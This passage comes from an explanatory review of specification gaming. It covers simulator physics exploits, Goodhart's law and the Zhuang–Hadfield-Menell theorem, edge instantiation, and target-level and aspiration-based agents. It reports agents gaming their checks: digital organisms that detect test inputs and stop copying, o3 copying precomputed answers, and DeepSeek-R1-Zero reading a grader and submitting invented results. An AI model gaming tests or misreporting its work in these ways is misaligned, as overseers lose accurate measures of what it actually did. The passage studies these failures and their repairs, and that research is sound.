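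Drag from the water can absorb the small energy gain from a slow movement but not the large gain from a fast one. This would explain why the simulator worked well for typical motion and why the creatures evolved to twitch. Shorter time steps help only partly, because the energy grows at a rate of about ω²h, where ω is the angular frequency of the movement and h is the length of the step. If the step were halved, a creature could restore the old rate by twitching about 1.4 times as fast. A common fix is to calculate the new velocity first and use it to update the position, which keeps the spring's energy within bounds if the steps are short enough.

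Collisions can also provide free energy, because many engines check for contact only at the end of a step. A foot moving down at 2 metres per second covers 2 centimetres in a step of a hundredth of a second, so it can be 2 centimetres below the ground before any force has slowed it. The engine then detects the overlap d and pushes the foot out, often with a spring-like force kd, which does ½kd² of work. A real springy floor would have taken the same energy from the foot on its way down, but the simulated foot kept its speed. Since d is proportional to the length of the step, a step ten times as long can give a hundred times as much free energy.

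Nick Cheney and his colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator estimated how stable each body was and used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and with the resulting long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground, the engine pushed them out, and the robots vibrated quickly across the floor. The researchers fixed this by increasing the damping on contact with the ground, raising the minimum body size and changing how the time step was calculated. Karl Sims's jumping creatures exploited a simpler collision bug. When they knocked the corners of two body parts together in a certain way, an error threw them into the air.

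OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, which Dharna and colleagues also describe, exploited the physics engine without needing extra energy. Two teams played among movable boxes, walls and ramps. The engine let an agent apply a force to itself even when it was not on the ground, so seekers learned to jump onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter. A real agent on a box would have to push the box backwards to push itself forwards, but the simulation applied no opposite force. The hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at just the right angle, so that the ramps passed through the wall and the seekers could not use them.

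### Recent robot simulations

Contact errors still occur in the physics engines that researchers use to test robots. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) recorded each physics step as more than ten robot models attempted tasks in five sets of benchmarks. In one episode, a robot placed a can in a basket and let go. Within one 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure by the robot.

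Zhou and colleagues traced such cases to collision detection in the PhysX engine. Because of a fixed threshold, PhysX handled the small pieces of a thin basket wall incorrectly and reported an overlap of about 2 centimetres where the can and wall did not touch. It then removed the false overlap in a single 4-millisecond step, which meant moving the can 21.5 millimetres at 5.4 metres per second. In a test with 300 positions of the can, PhysX threw it out of place 91% of the time, compared with 5% for MuJoCo, another engine, which spread the correction over about 39 milliseconds. With a smaller threshold in PhysX, one robot model succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before.

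Here the error mostly hurt the robot, and the benchmark's own scripted demonstrations failed in the same way. But the error sometimes helped the robot. In 19 of the same model's successful episodes, the engine threw an object. When Zhou and colleagues replayed those episodes with a limit on the speed of the correction, 10 of them failed. Training on such a benchmark could therefore reinforce behaviour that succeeds only because of the error.

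A model can also be accurate under normal conditions and misleading outside them. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues used a simple model of water to train a controller for a soft robotic fish (*All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, 2026). The model's thrust depends on the square of the tail's speed, and that speed is proportional to the size of the stroke times its frequency. A 30-degree stroke once per second therefore gives the same thrust as a 3-degree stroke ten times per second. When the agent controlled the motor directly, it settled on a small, fast flutter, much like Sims's swimmers.

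Limiting the motor's speed did not help, because the agent could reach the same speed with a smaller and faster stroke. Smoothing the commands worked while the fish swam forwards but less well when the stroke reversed. Maloney and colleagues finally had the agent choose the settings of a rhythmic stroke, and capped its frequency to match the range in which they had measured the water's effects. In simulation, this kept 97% of the power in the tail's velocity within that range, up from 44% with direct control. The real fish then came within 5 centimetres of 11 of 22 fixed targets in an outdoor pool. Maloney and colleagues never tried the flutter on the real fish, so they don't know whether it would have failed.

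*ConCent* (2026) applies a similar approach to robot arms. It allows the agent only the kinds of contact that occur in a real demonstration, and the resulting policies worked on real tasks such as insertion, where unrestricted training did not transfer reliably.

It is particularly hard to tell where a simulator learned from data stops being accurate. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which an agent practised the game Doom inside a neural network's imitation of it. The agent moved in ways that kept the imitation's monsters from ever firing, but this did not work in the real game. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) found a similar failure with ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. The paper's rebuilt simulators learned from 10,000 rows of recorded walking that included no falls. When agents trained inside these simulators, at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes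 ended in a fall. In tests with physics, the same agents fell in all 80 episodes.

In effect, these agents trained without the termination that should have penalized bad walking. Data on falls would help, but the agents' movements also deviated from the recordings more than six times as much as a successful policy's, so the simulators were probably wrong about more than falling. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes training the simulator and the policy as adversaries in a game, so that the simulator improves where an agent would exploit it.

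### Telling a simulator exploit from a faulty goal function

The goal function is at fault if the odd behaviour would score just as high in a corrected simulator. A designer can often test this without knowing what the simulator's error is, by replaying the behaviour with shorter time steps or a gentler collision correction and scoring it with the same goal function. Sims's tall creatures would still score well because falling over is physically realistic, but his twitching swimmers would slow down and score lower.

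Changing the physics in a replay can also affect behaviour that did not rely on an error, so Zhou and colleagues repeated each recorded episode exactly and limited the correction speed only from 0.1 seconds before the suspicious contact to 0.2 seconds after it. As a control, they applied the same limit to 133 episodes without such a contact, and no outcome changed. When they kept the limit on throughout new episodes, one model's success rate on a basket task fell from 90% to 50%, even though only 2 of the 20 original episodes had contained an error.

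Running the policy in a different engine is a rougher test. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) warns that engines solve the physics differently, so settings that match a real robot in one may not match it in another. Results on a real robot can also be ambiguous. For *The Open Ant* (2026), Lupu, Spieler and colleagues transferred ten policies from simulation to a real four-legged robot. All ten walked in the right direction, but the best one in simulation ranked sixth on the robot. A moderate loss of performance is therefore normal, but a policy that falls in every episode has probably relied on an error.

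Some failures can be classed as flaws in either the environment or the reward. Agents in the combat game StarCraft II learned to run out of the area in which the learning program controlled them. The game's own, fairly competent software then took over and won their battles. Dharna and colleagues class this as a flaw in the environment because the researchers changed the rules at the edge of the area. They add that it would have counted as a flaw in the reward if the researchers had instead penalised the agents for leaving.

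The choice of repair can also depend on what the designer can change. An agent in Minecraft learned to make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it, by clicking on the item in the recipe book and closing the inventory at the right moment. The item was useless, but the reward function counted it. The game's makers could remove the glitch. A research team that cannot change the game can instead reward crafting events, which the glitch does not trigger.

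## Why the best score often lies at an extreme

Even if the scoring code and the simulated physics contain no errors, the best score may lie at a boundary. Suppose an agent divides 10 units of effort between two goods, x and y, and the goal function scores only x. Each unit that goes to y is one fewer for x and lowers the score by a point, so the best plan is x = 10 and y = 0, even though the goal function doesn't penalize y.

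Adding y to the score does not necessarily prevent an extreme plan. With a score of 1.01x + y, the best plan is still x = 10 and y = 0. Because the score and the budget are both linear, each unit moved from y to x adds the same 0.01 points, so the score keeps rising until y reaches 0.

The harm depends on what the goods are worth to the owner. Suppose z units of either good are worth 1 − 2⁻ᶻ, so each further unit is worth half as much as the one before. Suppose also that the agent can push y below zero, for example by running up a debt, to free more effort for x.

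| x | y | Score | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.94 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 13 | −3 | 13 | −6.00 |
| 20 | −10 | 20 | −1,022 |

If the agent starts at x = 2, its first three units of movement benefit the owner. A designer who watches only early training could easily conclude that the score is right.

### Russell's observation

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that optimising an objective that covers only some of a system's variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that people may care about one of those variables.

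The best score does not always lie at an extreme, because an agent has reason to change an unscored variable only if doing so raises the score. If y had its own budget, the agent would have no reason to reduce y. The agent will also preserve an unscored good that it needs. Suppose a robot has 10 hours to divide between work and maintenance, and its output is the hours of work multiplied by the hours of maintenance. The best plan is five hours of each, although the score counts only output.

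The online essay *AGI is likely to be cautious* objects that extreme values are likely only when the agent knows its environment perfectly. It argues that an uncertain agent will avoid changes it cannot undo. One reader replied that this shows only that caution is possible, not that it is likely. The two-good problem supports this reply. If each unit of x yields either 0 or 2 points with equal probability, the expected score is still x, and the agent still allocates nothing to y. Uncertainty gives the agent a reason to preserve y only if y might later help to produce x.

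### The theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an incomplete score is certain to do harm. In their model, the world has L attributes, and the owner's utility rises continuously with each of them. A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so lowering one attribute frees resources for another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The goal function scores fewer than L attributes and rises with each one it scores. The agent can take any route through possible states, as long as its score approaches the highest value available or grows without limit.

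Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every unscored attribute ends at its lowest value. Otherwise the agent could lower that attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise a scored one, and get a higher score, so the state would not have been final.

This isn't necessarily bad for the owner, so the main theorem adds a condition. For every utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u must form a compact set (one that is bounded and includes its edges). Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable. Then, if an unscored attribute can fall far enough, the agent eventually pushes utility down to any given level, however low.

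The proof starts with the set of states whose utility is at least u. This set is compact, so one of its states, s\*, has the highest score. Lowering an unscored attribute of s\* a little and raising a scored one gives a state with a higher score than s\*, so its utility must be below u. If an agent's score keeps approaching the maximum, it will eventually stay above the score of s\*, and utility will then stay below u.

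Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the guarantee fails without the compactness condition. If the owner in the two-good problem valued x + y, every division of the effort would be worth 10, and the agent could move along that line forever without doing harm.

In many cases, diminishing returns for the owner are enough to satisfy the condition. An attribute's sensitivity is the utility gained by raising it slightly, divided by the resources this uses. The condition holds if every sensitivity shrinks towards zero as its attribute grows, utility and resource use are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and the resources needed to raise an attribute slightly never fall close to zero. The values in the table meet all three requirements.

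Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of all four, but the score counts only the first two. The squares of the four can total at most 100. If the system starts with 1 for each scored attribute and 7 for each unscored one, utility is 16. If the scored pair then rise together while the others fall together, utility climbs to 20, when all four equal 5, and then drops to 14.1 as diversity and well-being reach zero.

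The attribute stops falling at zero because a negative value also has a positive square and so uses up resources. Strictly, this breaks the assumption that lowering an attribute always frees resources. Many quantities in a simulator also stop at or near zero, which limits the harm. The theorem is more worrying for quantities without a nearby floor, such as debt or accumulated damage.

### When the best point is not at an extreme

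Diminishing returns in the goal function itself can move the best point away from the edge. If the score uses the owner's formula for both goods, the agent divides its effort equally. Errors in the weights also matter less. If the designer weights x four times too heavily, the agent chooses x = 6 and y = 4, which is worth 1.92 to the owner instead of 1.94. With the linear score, a 1% error sent all the effort to x.

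Diminishing returns protect only the goods that the score includes. Suppose an agent has ten units of effort to divide between x and y, and its score is 1 − 2⁻ˣ, which leaves out y. The tenth unit of x adds only about 0.001 points, but the agent still spends it on x because using it elsewhere adds nothing. With a small penalty of 0.01 points per unit of effort, the agent would stop at about x = 6.1 and leave 3.9 units for other uses.

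*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* argues that a factory AI that has to produce as many widgets as possible gains from controlling more and more of the world, whereas one that has to produce 15 might just do its job. The essay adds, however, that random disturbances restore some of the incentive to seek control.

### Proxies that fail only in extreme states

A score that omits nothing can still fail at an extreme if the designer fitted it to ordinary conditions. Suppose the true value of a setting s is s − s³/300, but the designer has only seen settings between 0 and 3. In that range, s alone approximates the true value with an error of at most 3%. The true value peaks at s = 10, where it is 6.7. An agent that maximises s and can raise it to at most 20 will set it to 20, where the true value is −6.7.

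In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call this extremal Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. They distinguish two forms. In the first, the proxy is a simplification that was accurate enough in the observed range, as in the example with s. In the second, the relationship changes past some point, as when wind speed follows one pattern with height in the lowest layer of the atmosphere and another above it. The energy model that let carbon atoms collapse onto one point also worked well until the search left the ordinary range.

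The two kinds of failure need different repairs. A designer can often find an omitted good by checking what the formula leaves out, and can then add it. An extremal failure doesn't show up in the formula or in ordinary data, so the designer has to keep the agent within the range that data covers or collect data from outside it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an article on agents that are part of the world they act in, considers such failures harder to foresee than those caused by noise, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

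Ordinary noise does much less damage. Suppose the score is the goal plus an independent error, both are normally distributed, and the goal has three times the variance of the error. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives a formula by which the expected goal among those scoring above a high cutoff is about three quarters of the cutoff. Selecting for higher scores still improves the goal, but by less than the score rises.

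Rare, enormous errors are more dangerous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if large errors are common enough compared with large values of the goal, the score and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. In one example, the expected goal falls to its minimum as the score rises, though Majka and El-Mhamdi built the example so that large errors tend to occur where the goal is small. Number overflows and collision glitches resemble these errors because they seldom happen in ordinary runs but can have a huge effect on the score.

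### Edge instantiation

In *Edge instantiation*, an essay last edited in 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the much broader claim that for most goals people might write or teach, a very capable agent will find a maximum that looks bizarre to them. His example is an early proposal to build AI that makes people smile, with smiles defined by pictures. Yudkowsky replied that the maximum would be a universe full of microscopic smiley faces, since more faces fit if each one is smaller.

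The argument depends on the maximum lying at an edge. Yudkowsky supports this with examples and Russell's observation, but doesn't prove it. A count of smiles has its maximum at an edge because the millionth smile adds as much as the first. But a score that levels off and includes the other things people care about can have its maximum away from the edges.

It also assumes that human values are too complex to write down in full. Yudkowsky accepts that if they were simple, the most extreme solution would be exactly what people wanted. The assumption is plausible for an agent that acts on the whole world, but many simulated tasks have goals that can be written down in full. A chess program can pursue checkmate without limit, and in the corridor with c = 1 the best policy is to walk straight to the goal.

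The argument also assumes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent can be highly capable without caring what its designers meant. This is hard to dispute for hand-written scores, since an evolutionary search has no access to the designer's intentions. Language models are less clear-cut, because they learn from human text and can often tell what people want. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that when the prompt told models to skip any task they could not solve, the rate of made-up answers to the empty file fell below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. Instructions against specific exploits worked less well in coding tests that contained a faulty check. Models therefore respond to stated intentions, but not reliably, and designers can only forbid the exploits they think of.

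### Whether repairs only move the problem

Yudkowsky also expects simple repairs to fail. In one of his thought experiments, an agent told to fill a cauldron floods the workplace. The designer then forbids the agent to move more than 50 kilograms, so it builds other machines to move the water. Yudkowsky makes the same argument about goals that can only be met or unmet.

*Nearest unblocked strategy* gives the reasoning behind this. If the designer bans a high-scoring behaviour, a very similar one just outside the ban will probably score almost as well. According to the essay, this is likely when the agent searches for whatever achieves its goal, the possible behaviours are too varied to list, and no formula fully defines what people want. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, a ban on the centre square works because anyone can check that no other square plays the same role.

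The two-good problem illustrates both sides of the dispute. If the designer requires y to be at least 1, the agent chooses exactly 1. The best point is still at an edge, but the value to the owner rises from 1.00 to 1.50, and a minimum of 5 would solve the problem completely. But if a third, unscored good shared the same budget, the agent would respond to a minimum for y by cutting the third good to zero.

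Peter Krcah changed the score for his jumping creatures to rule out motionless towers, but some creatures then earned high scores by toppling over. Both scores rewarded tall bodies, so the change didn't remove the cause of the problem. Measuring the height of the body's lowest point above the ground at each moment would have removed it, because a tower, or a creature that topples with one end on the ground, always has a lowest point at height zero.

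Many other exploits in the collection by Lehman and colleagues stopped after one or two fixes. Robots in the video game NERO evolved a wiggle that carried them up vertical walls. After the developers fixed the bug in the game engine, the robots walked around the walls. In another experiment, neural networks had to learn which items were poisonous, but food and poison always alternated. The networks ignored the items and reversed their last result, until the researchers randomised the order.

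Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms that copy themselves, and wanted to stop mutations from making them copy faster. After each mutation, his program measured the organism's speed in a separate test environment and deleted the organism if it was faster than its parent. Speeds rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and might still copy faster afterwards. Ofria finally tracked copying speed in the normal environment and deleted any organism about to outpace its ancestors.

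Most of the repairs that lasted removed the cause, by correcting the physics, breaking the accidental pattern or measuring the intended quantity directly. Repairs that only excluded one bad result were more likely to lead to another, as when the carbon search broke a second physical law. But the collection can't be used to estimate how often repairs succeed, because its editors chose 32 stories from 90 submissions and researchers may have missed later exploits.

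Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated repairs to the score can help. If the owner regularly rewrites it to cover the attributes with the highest sensitivity, each stage can improve utility until the most sensitive unscored attribute is as sensitive as the scored ones. In the two-good problem, scoring x from x = 2 onwards helps until both goods reach 5. The result requires an agent that wastes no resources, changes the world slowly compared with the updates, and does not obstruct them. If the agent might waste resources, the owner can rule out a loss only by switching it off immediately.

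Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured how repairs to the test environments affected language-model agents that work with files and code. The original environments followed common practice and left some of the grading material within the agent's reach. In one run, OpenAI's o3 model was supposed to search a 50-megabyte log, but it found a file of precomputed answers and copied them, taking two steps instead of about eight. Thaman restricted file access, protected the grading code and checked intermediate steps. Exploits fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The combination worked better than any single measure. Thaman expects diminishing returns as models improve, because they may find subtler exploits.

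### Stronger agents and sudden changes

Yudkowsky's argument also implies that a goal function can work with a weak agent and fail with a stronger one that searches more possibilities. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was an early systematic test of this. It used nine proxy rewards across simulators of road traffic, a COVID epidemic and blood glucose control, and the Atari game Riverraid. Each proxy was paired with a "true" reward that the agent did not see. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some replaced one measure with another, and one measured traffic only near a merge.

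In one case, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway. It was trained on a proxy that rewarded high average speed rather than on the true reward, which favoured short commutes. Small neural networks learned to merge. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road, which kept the average speed high because the more numerous cars on the motorway did not have to slow down.

Suppose ten cars travel at 20 metres per second if one of them merges, but the other nine can travel at 25 if that car stops instead. Stopping raises the average speed from 20 to 22.5 metres per second, but the stopped car never arrives. Average speed and average commute time agree well in flowing traffic, but they disagree when a car stops, because its speed can't fall below zero while its commute time has no upper limit.

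Pan and colleagues varied the size of the networks by factors of 100 to 10,000. With five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned a lower true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. In the traffic simulation, the cars controlled by small networks probably merged because those networks had failed to learn the policy with the highest proxy score. This failure hid the fault in the goal function, and the gradual improvement beforehand would not have warned a designer.

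Other kinds of capability had similar effects. Finer control of the car lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same. More COVID testing, which gave the agent better information, lowered the true reward slightly. In Riverraid, where the proxy penalised jerky movement too lightly, longer training first raised the true reward and then reduced it.

The other four proxies caused no such decline as networks grew. One rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks trained on it also scored more points in the game because they passed more checkpoints. Some agents instead exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game ran on. Whether a decline counts as a failure also depends on the chosen true reward. The larger glucose controllers reduced patients' health risk but used more insulin. Pan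 and colleagues counted this as a failure because their true reward was the cost of treatment, but many patients would disagree.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of language models suggest that the kind of training affects specification gaming at least as much as general capability does. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first more reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second models gamed specifications 32% to 170% more often. The relative increase averaged 301% in coding tests and 43% in the others, perhaps because much of the training had used coding problems. Capability explains part of the difference, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder tests to game them.

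Giving the same model more room to reason had a weaker effect. All six models tested this way gamed their specifications more often at high than at low reasoning effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one test in which more reasoning reduced gaming.

Thaman found exploit rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 models. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share the same architecture and initial training, but developers trained R1-Zero further mainly with reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's exploit rate was 13.9%, compared with 0.6% for V3. In one run, R1-Zero read the checking program, found that the program never opened the submitted model, and handed in invented results with an empty model file. Because all of the two models' later training differs, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

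The table gives results for five of the models. In the hard versions of the tasks, the honest solution takes more work while the available exploits stay the same.

| Model | Success rate | Exploits, standard tasks | Exploits, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
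| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 were about equally good at the tasks but exploited them at very different rates, so skill alone does not determine how often a model games its specification. All 13 models exploited the hard tasks more often, where an honest solution typically took 23 steps instead of 12. For models that started near zero, the individual increases are too small to be conclusive, but their consistent direction suggests that rarely exploiting easy tasks is weak evidence of how a model will behave on harder ones. Both studies used models released in 2025 or earlier, and newer models may behave differently.

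## Target levels and limited maximisation

In the two-good problem, the owner is best off when the agent stops at x = 5. A designer who knows this can score −(x − 5)² instead of x. The score then peaks at x = 5, so the agent gains nothing by taking more effort from y after reaching that point.

### Target levels

A goal function with a target level scores highest at that level and lower on either side of it. For a quantity h with target h\*, a common form is −(h − h\*)². Moving from 10 units away to 9 gains 19 points, while moving from 1 unit away to the target gains only 1. Biologists call the maintenance of such levels in a living body homeostasis. *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) applies the formula to an agent's own learning. When an internal "stress" signal rises above its target, the agent learns faster to correct whatever caused the stress.

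The squared-distance score is never above zero, so, like other all-negative rewards, it encourages an agent to end its episode early if it can. Adding a constant that makes ordinary steps positive removes this incentive.

If the target is out of reach, the agent again chooses an extreme value. With a target of x = 30 and a limit of 20, its best plan is x = 20, which is worth −1,022 to the owner.

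Random disturbances also restore some of the incentive to seek control, as mentioned earlier. The reason is that the average squared distance from the target splits into two parts:

E[(h − h\*)²] = (mean of h − h\*)² + variance of h

Once the mean is on target, the agent can improve its score only by suppressing fluctuations. A penalty-free band around the target reduces this incentive, but the agent still gains by preventing disturbances large enough to push h out of the band.

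*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) describes a variant that rewards the reduction in distance at each step. If Dₜ is the distance at time t, the distances in between cancel, as the potentials do in potential-based shaping, and the undiscounted return over T steps is D₀ − D_T. An agent could therefore starve for the whole episode, eat just before the end, and score as well as one that ate regularly. Discounting removes this loophole in a task that never ends, where the return becomes

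D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

so the distance at every step counts. The paper also gives its agents vulnerable bodies, which become harder to look after as their condition worsens, so waiting is risky.

### Several targets at once

An agent with several needs also requires a rule for combining them. Suppose a robot can end the day either 6 units short of water with the right amount of food, or 4.5 units short of both. It will choose the first plan if it minimises the sum of the shortfalls (6 against 9) or the sum of their squares (36 against 40.5), but the second if it minimises the largest shortfall (4.5 against 6).

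Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, uses the economic example of left and right shoes, which are perfect complements because a spare left shoe is worth almost nothing without a right one. Adding scores together treats goods as perfect substitutes, so plenty of one makes up for a lack of another. But food doesn't make up for a lack of water, which is a reason to score an agent by its least-satisfied need.

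But that rule fails when the agent cannot improve the worst-off need. If the well is dry and the robot will be 10 units short of water whatever it does, every food level within 10 units of its target gives the same score, so the robot has no reason to eat. Adding a small fraction of the total shortfall to the penalty would break the tie.

Adding the goals' scores together is riskier when one of the goals has no upper limit. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each gold coin, loses points equal to the square of its food shortfall, and can collect 5 coins in the time it takes to eat one unit of food. It will stop eating when it is 2.5 units short, because the next unit would save fewer than 5 points. If coins become ten times as plentiful, it will accept a shortfall of 25 units. Pihlakas cites a proposal by Vamplew and colleagues to satisfy safety goals up to a threshold before counting anything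 else. He suggests treating many safety goals as soft constraints, which the agent can trade away a little, but whose weight grows exponentially with the deviation.

### Target levels in simulated worlds

Pihlakas tested these ideas in gridworlds that extend those of Leike and colleagues. The agent moves around a five-by-five area. In the Food Unbounded world, more food is always better. In the homeostasis worlds, eating still earns points, but the agent loses points when its food level is too low or too high.

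He trained three standard learning algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C, each with three network designs. Each training run lasted about a million steps and was followed by 100 test episodes of 400 steps. He repeated this 100 times. The language model GPT-4o-mini had one training episode and one test episode. A random agent and a set of handwritten rules served as rough lower and upper bounds. The table gives average scores on layouts not used in training.

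| World | Random | Best trained agent | GPT-4o-mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food Unbounded | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food, with a target range | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink, with target ranges | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| The same, plus gold and silver | −176.47 | −173.47 | −167.60 | 16.82 |

The best agents found food as well as the handwritten rules did, but with a target range they did little better than chance. The handwritten rules scored far higher under the same goal function, so the problem was in the learning. With one target range, training and testing on a single fixed layout raised the best score only to −72.91.

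The averages don't show whether an agent overate or starved. GPT-4o-mini's score with two needs is exactly double its score with one, as we would expect if the model neither ate nor drank.

### Language models with one target and with two

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the map and gave the models only numbers. It tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on four tasks, with ten runs of 100 steps per model. In the simplest task, the model chooses how much to eat, and its level then changes by a random amount between −5 and 3. Each unit eaten earns 1 point. If the level is more than 10 units from its target, the model loses 10 points for every unit of that distance. The prompt shows these scores separately, along with the full history of the run.

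Both models mostly kept a single level near its target. With two independent levels, they often did well at first and then let one rise far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini managed both for about 40 steps, then began to overfeed the second and finished 227 units above its target. In another, it ate more and more until the second level was 10,978 above a target of 100. Near the end, it was gaining 325 points per meal but losing almost 110,000 points per step because of the excess.

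The published formulas, read literally, apply the penalty to the level before each meal, so the last meal of an episode would incur no penalty, however large it was. The models started overeating long before the last step, so this loophole does not explain their behaviour.

Another task has no target levels but gives diminishing returns. The model divides up to 10 units per step between two totals that start at 110 and 120, and its reward depends on their logarithms. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first total from step 11 onwards and finished with 1,076 and 154. By the published formula, this earned about 254 points, while an even split would have earned about 337. A separate penalty for imbalance had reached 460 points per step by the end. Telling the models to balance the two totals helped, but did not prevent all such failures.

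The fourth task involves a renewable stock that cannot exceed 20 units. GPT-4o mini let it fill up and then harvested two, three and four units in rotation. When the stock was full, a harvest of five would have grown back completely by the next step, so the model could have taken more without depleting the stock.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose point out that none of this is specification gaming, because the intended behaviour also scored highest. One of their hypotheses is that the models copied the pattern of their own recent actions instead of responding to the levels. Another is that training had taught the models to add up scores and maximise the total. They tested neither. They present selected runs without failure rates, and both models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models would do this.

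### Satisficers

A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a threshold. It does not need to find the highest-scoring plan, but it may still choose it. In the two-good problem with the original score x, a satisficer with a threshold of 5 accepts x = 5, x = 13 and x = 20, which are worth 1.94, −6.00 and −1,022 to the owner.

Yudkowsky discusses this design as a possible answer to edge instantiation, and distinguishes it from a similar-looking one in which the goal is worth only 0 or 1. In his cauldron example, the score is 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, so extra water earns nothing. But the agent can never be certain that the cauldron is full, and an agent that maximises its expected score will still try to raise the probability from 99.9% to 99.99%. It might build helpers that keep refilling the cauldron in case one breaks down.

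A deduction for effort can stop an agent from endlessly raising its chance of success. Suppose success scores 1, each helper cuts the chance of failure tenfold, and the goal function deducts 0.001 per helper. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to the expected score, which is more than the deduction, but going from 99.9% to 99.99% adds only 0.0009, so the agent stops at 99.9%. The deduction has to cover every resource the agent might use, or the agent will switch to one that isn't covered.

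A true satisficer with a threshold of 0.999 doesn't need the extra helpers, but it may still use them. Yudkowsky argues that a single maximising step anywhere in its reasoning could select an extreme plan. For example, its plan generator might favour whichever plan takes the least disk space to compute. The satisficer might also build a second agent that maximises the score, since this would meet the threshold too.

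If a satisficer's threshold is above the highest attainable score, no plan qualifies, and if it equals that score, the satisficer has to behave like a maximiser.

### Aspiration-based agents

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) respond to such problems by also setting an upper limit. Their agent tries to bring the expected total of some measured quantity into a stated range, called its aspiration. If the aspiration is a 99% to 99.9% chance of a full cauldron, raising the chance to 99.99% would miss the goal.

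The agent first works backwards from the end of the episode to find the lowest and highest expected totals it can reach after each action. Suppose its target is an expected total of 4, and action A allows expected totals from 0 to 3 while action B allows 5 to 8. The agent can toss a coin to choose between them, then aim for 3 if it takes A and 5 if it takes B, which gives an average of 4. After each step, it adjusts its aim to the state it has reached, in a way that keeps the expected total for the whole episode at 4. If several actions each allow an expected total of 4, it can choose freely among them.

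The method also handles several measures at once. For instance, a shopper might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most 1 euro each. Dima and colleagues prove that the agent meets any attainable aspiration if its world model is correct and finite and no state can recur. Including a clock in the state satisfies the last condition.

Because the agent is free to choose among actions, its choice can also take safety criteria into account. One criterion measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried, and another measures how far it departs from a default policy. Dima and colleagues advise against strictly minimising any of these, because that would bring back the problems of maximisation. They would have the agent choose at random and use the criteria only to make some actions more likely than others.

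The guarantee covers only the average. A heating system that aims for an expected temperature of 20 degrees could choose at random between 0 and 40. A designer can discourage this by favouring actions that keep the variance low.

An agent must maximise if its aspiration is at the top of the attainable range. An agent with a lower aspiration may also have to maximise late in an episode. If a robot has to deliver 20 parcels in five days and can carry at most ten a day, it can stay idle for the first three days, but it must then work at its limit for the last two.

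Dima and colleagues demonstrate the method as a planning algorithm that uses a known model. They report only preliminary evidence, for a single measure, that an agent could learn the necessary values by trial and error.

### Quantilizers

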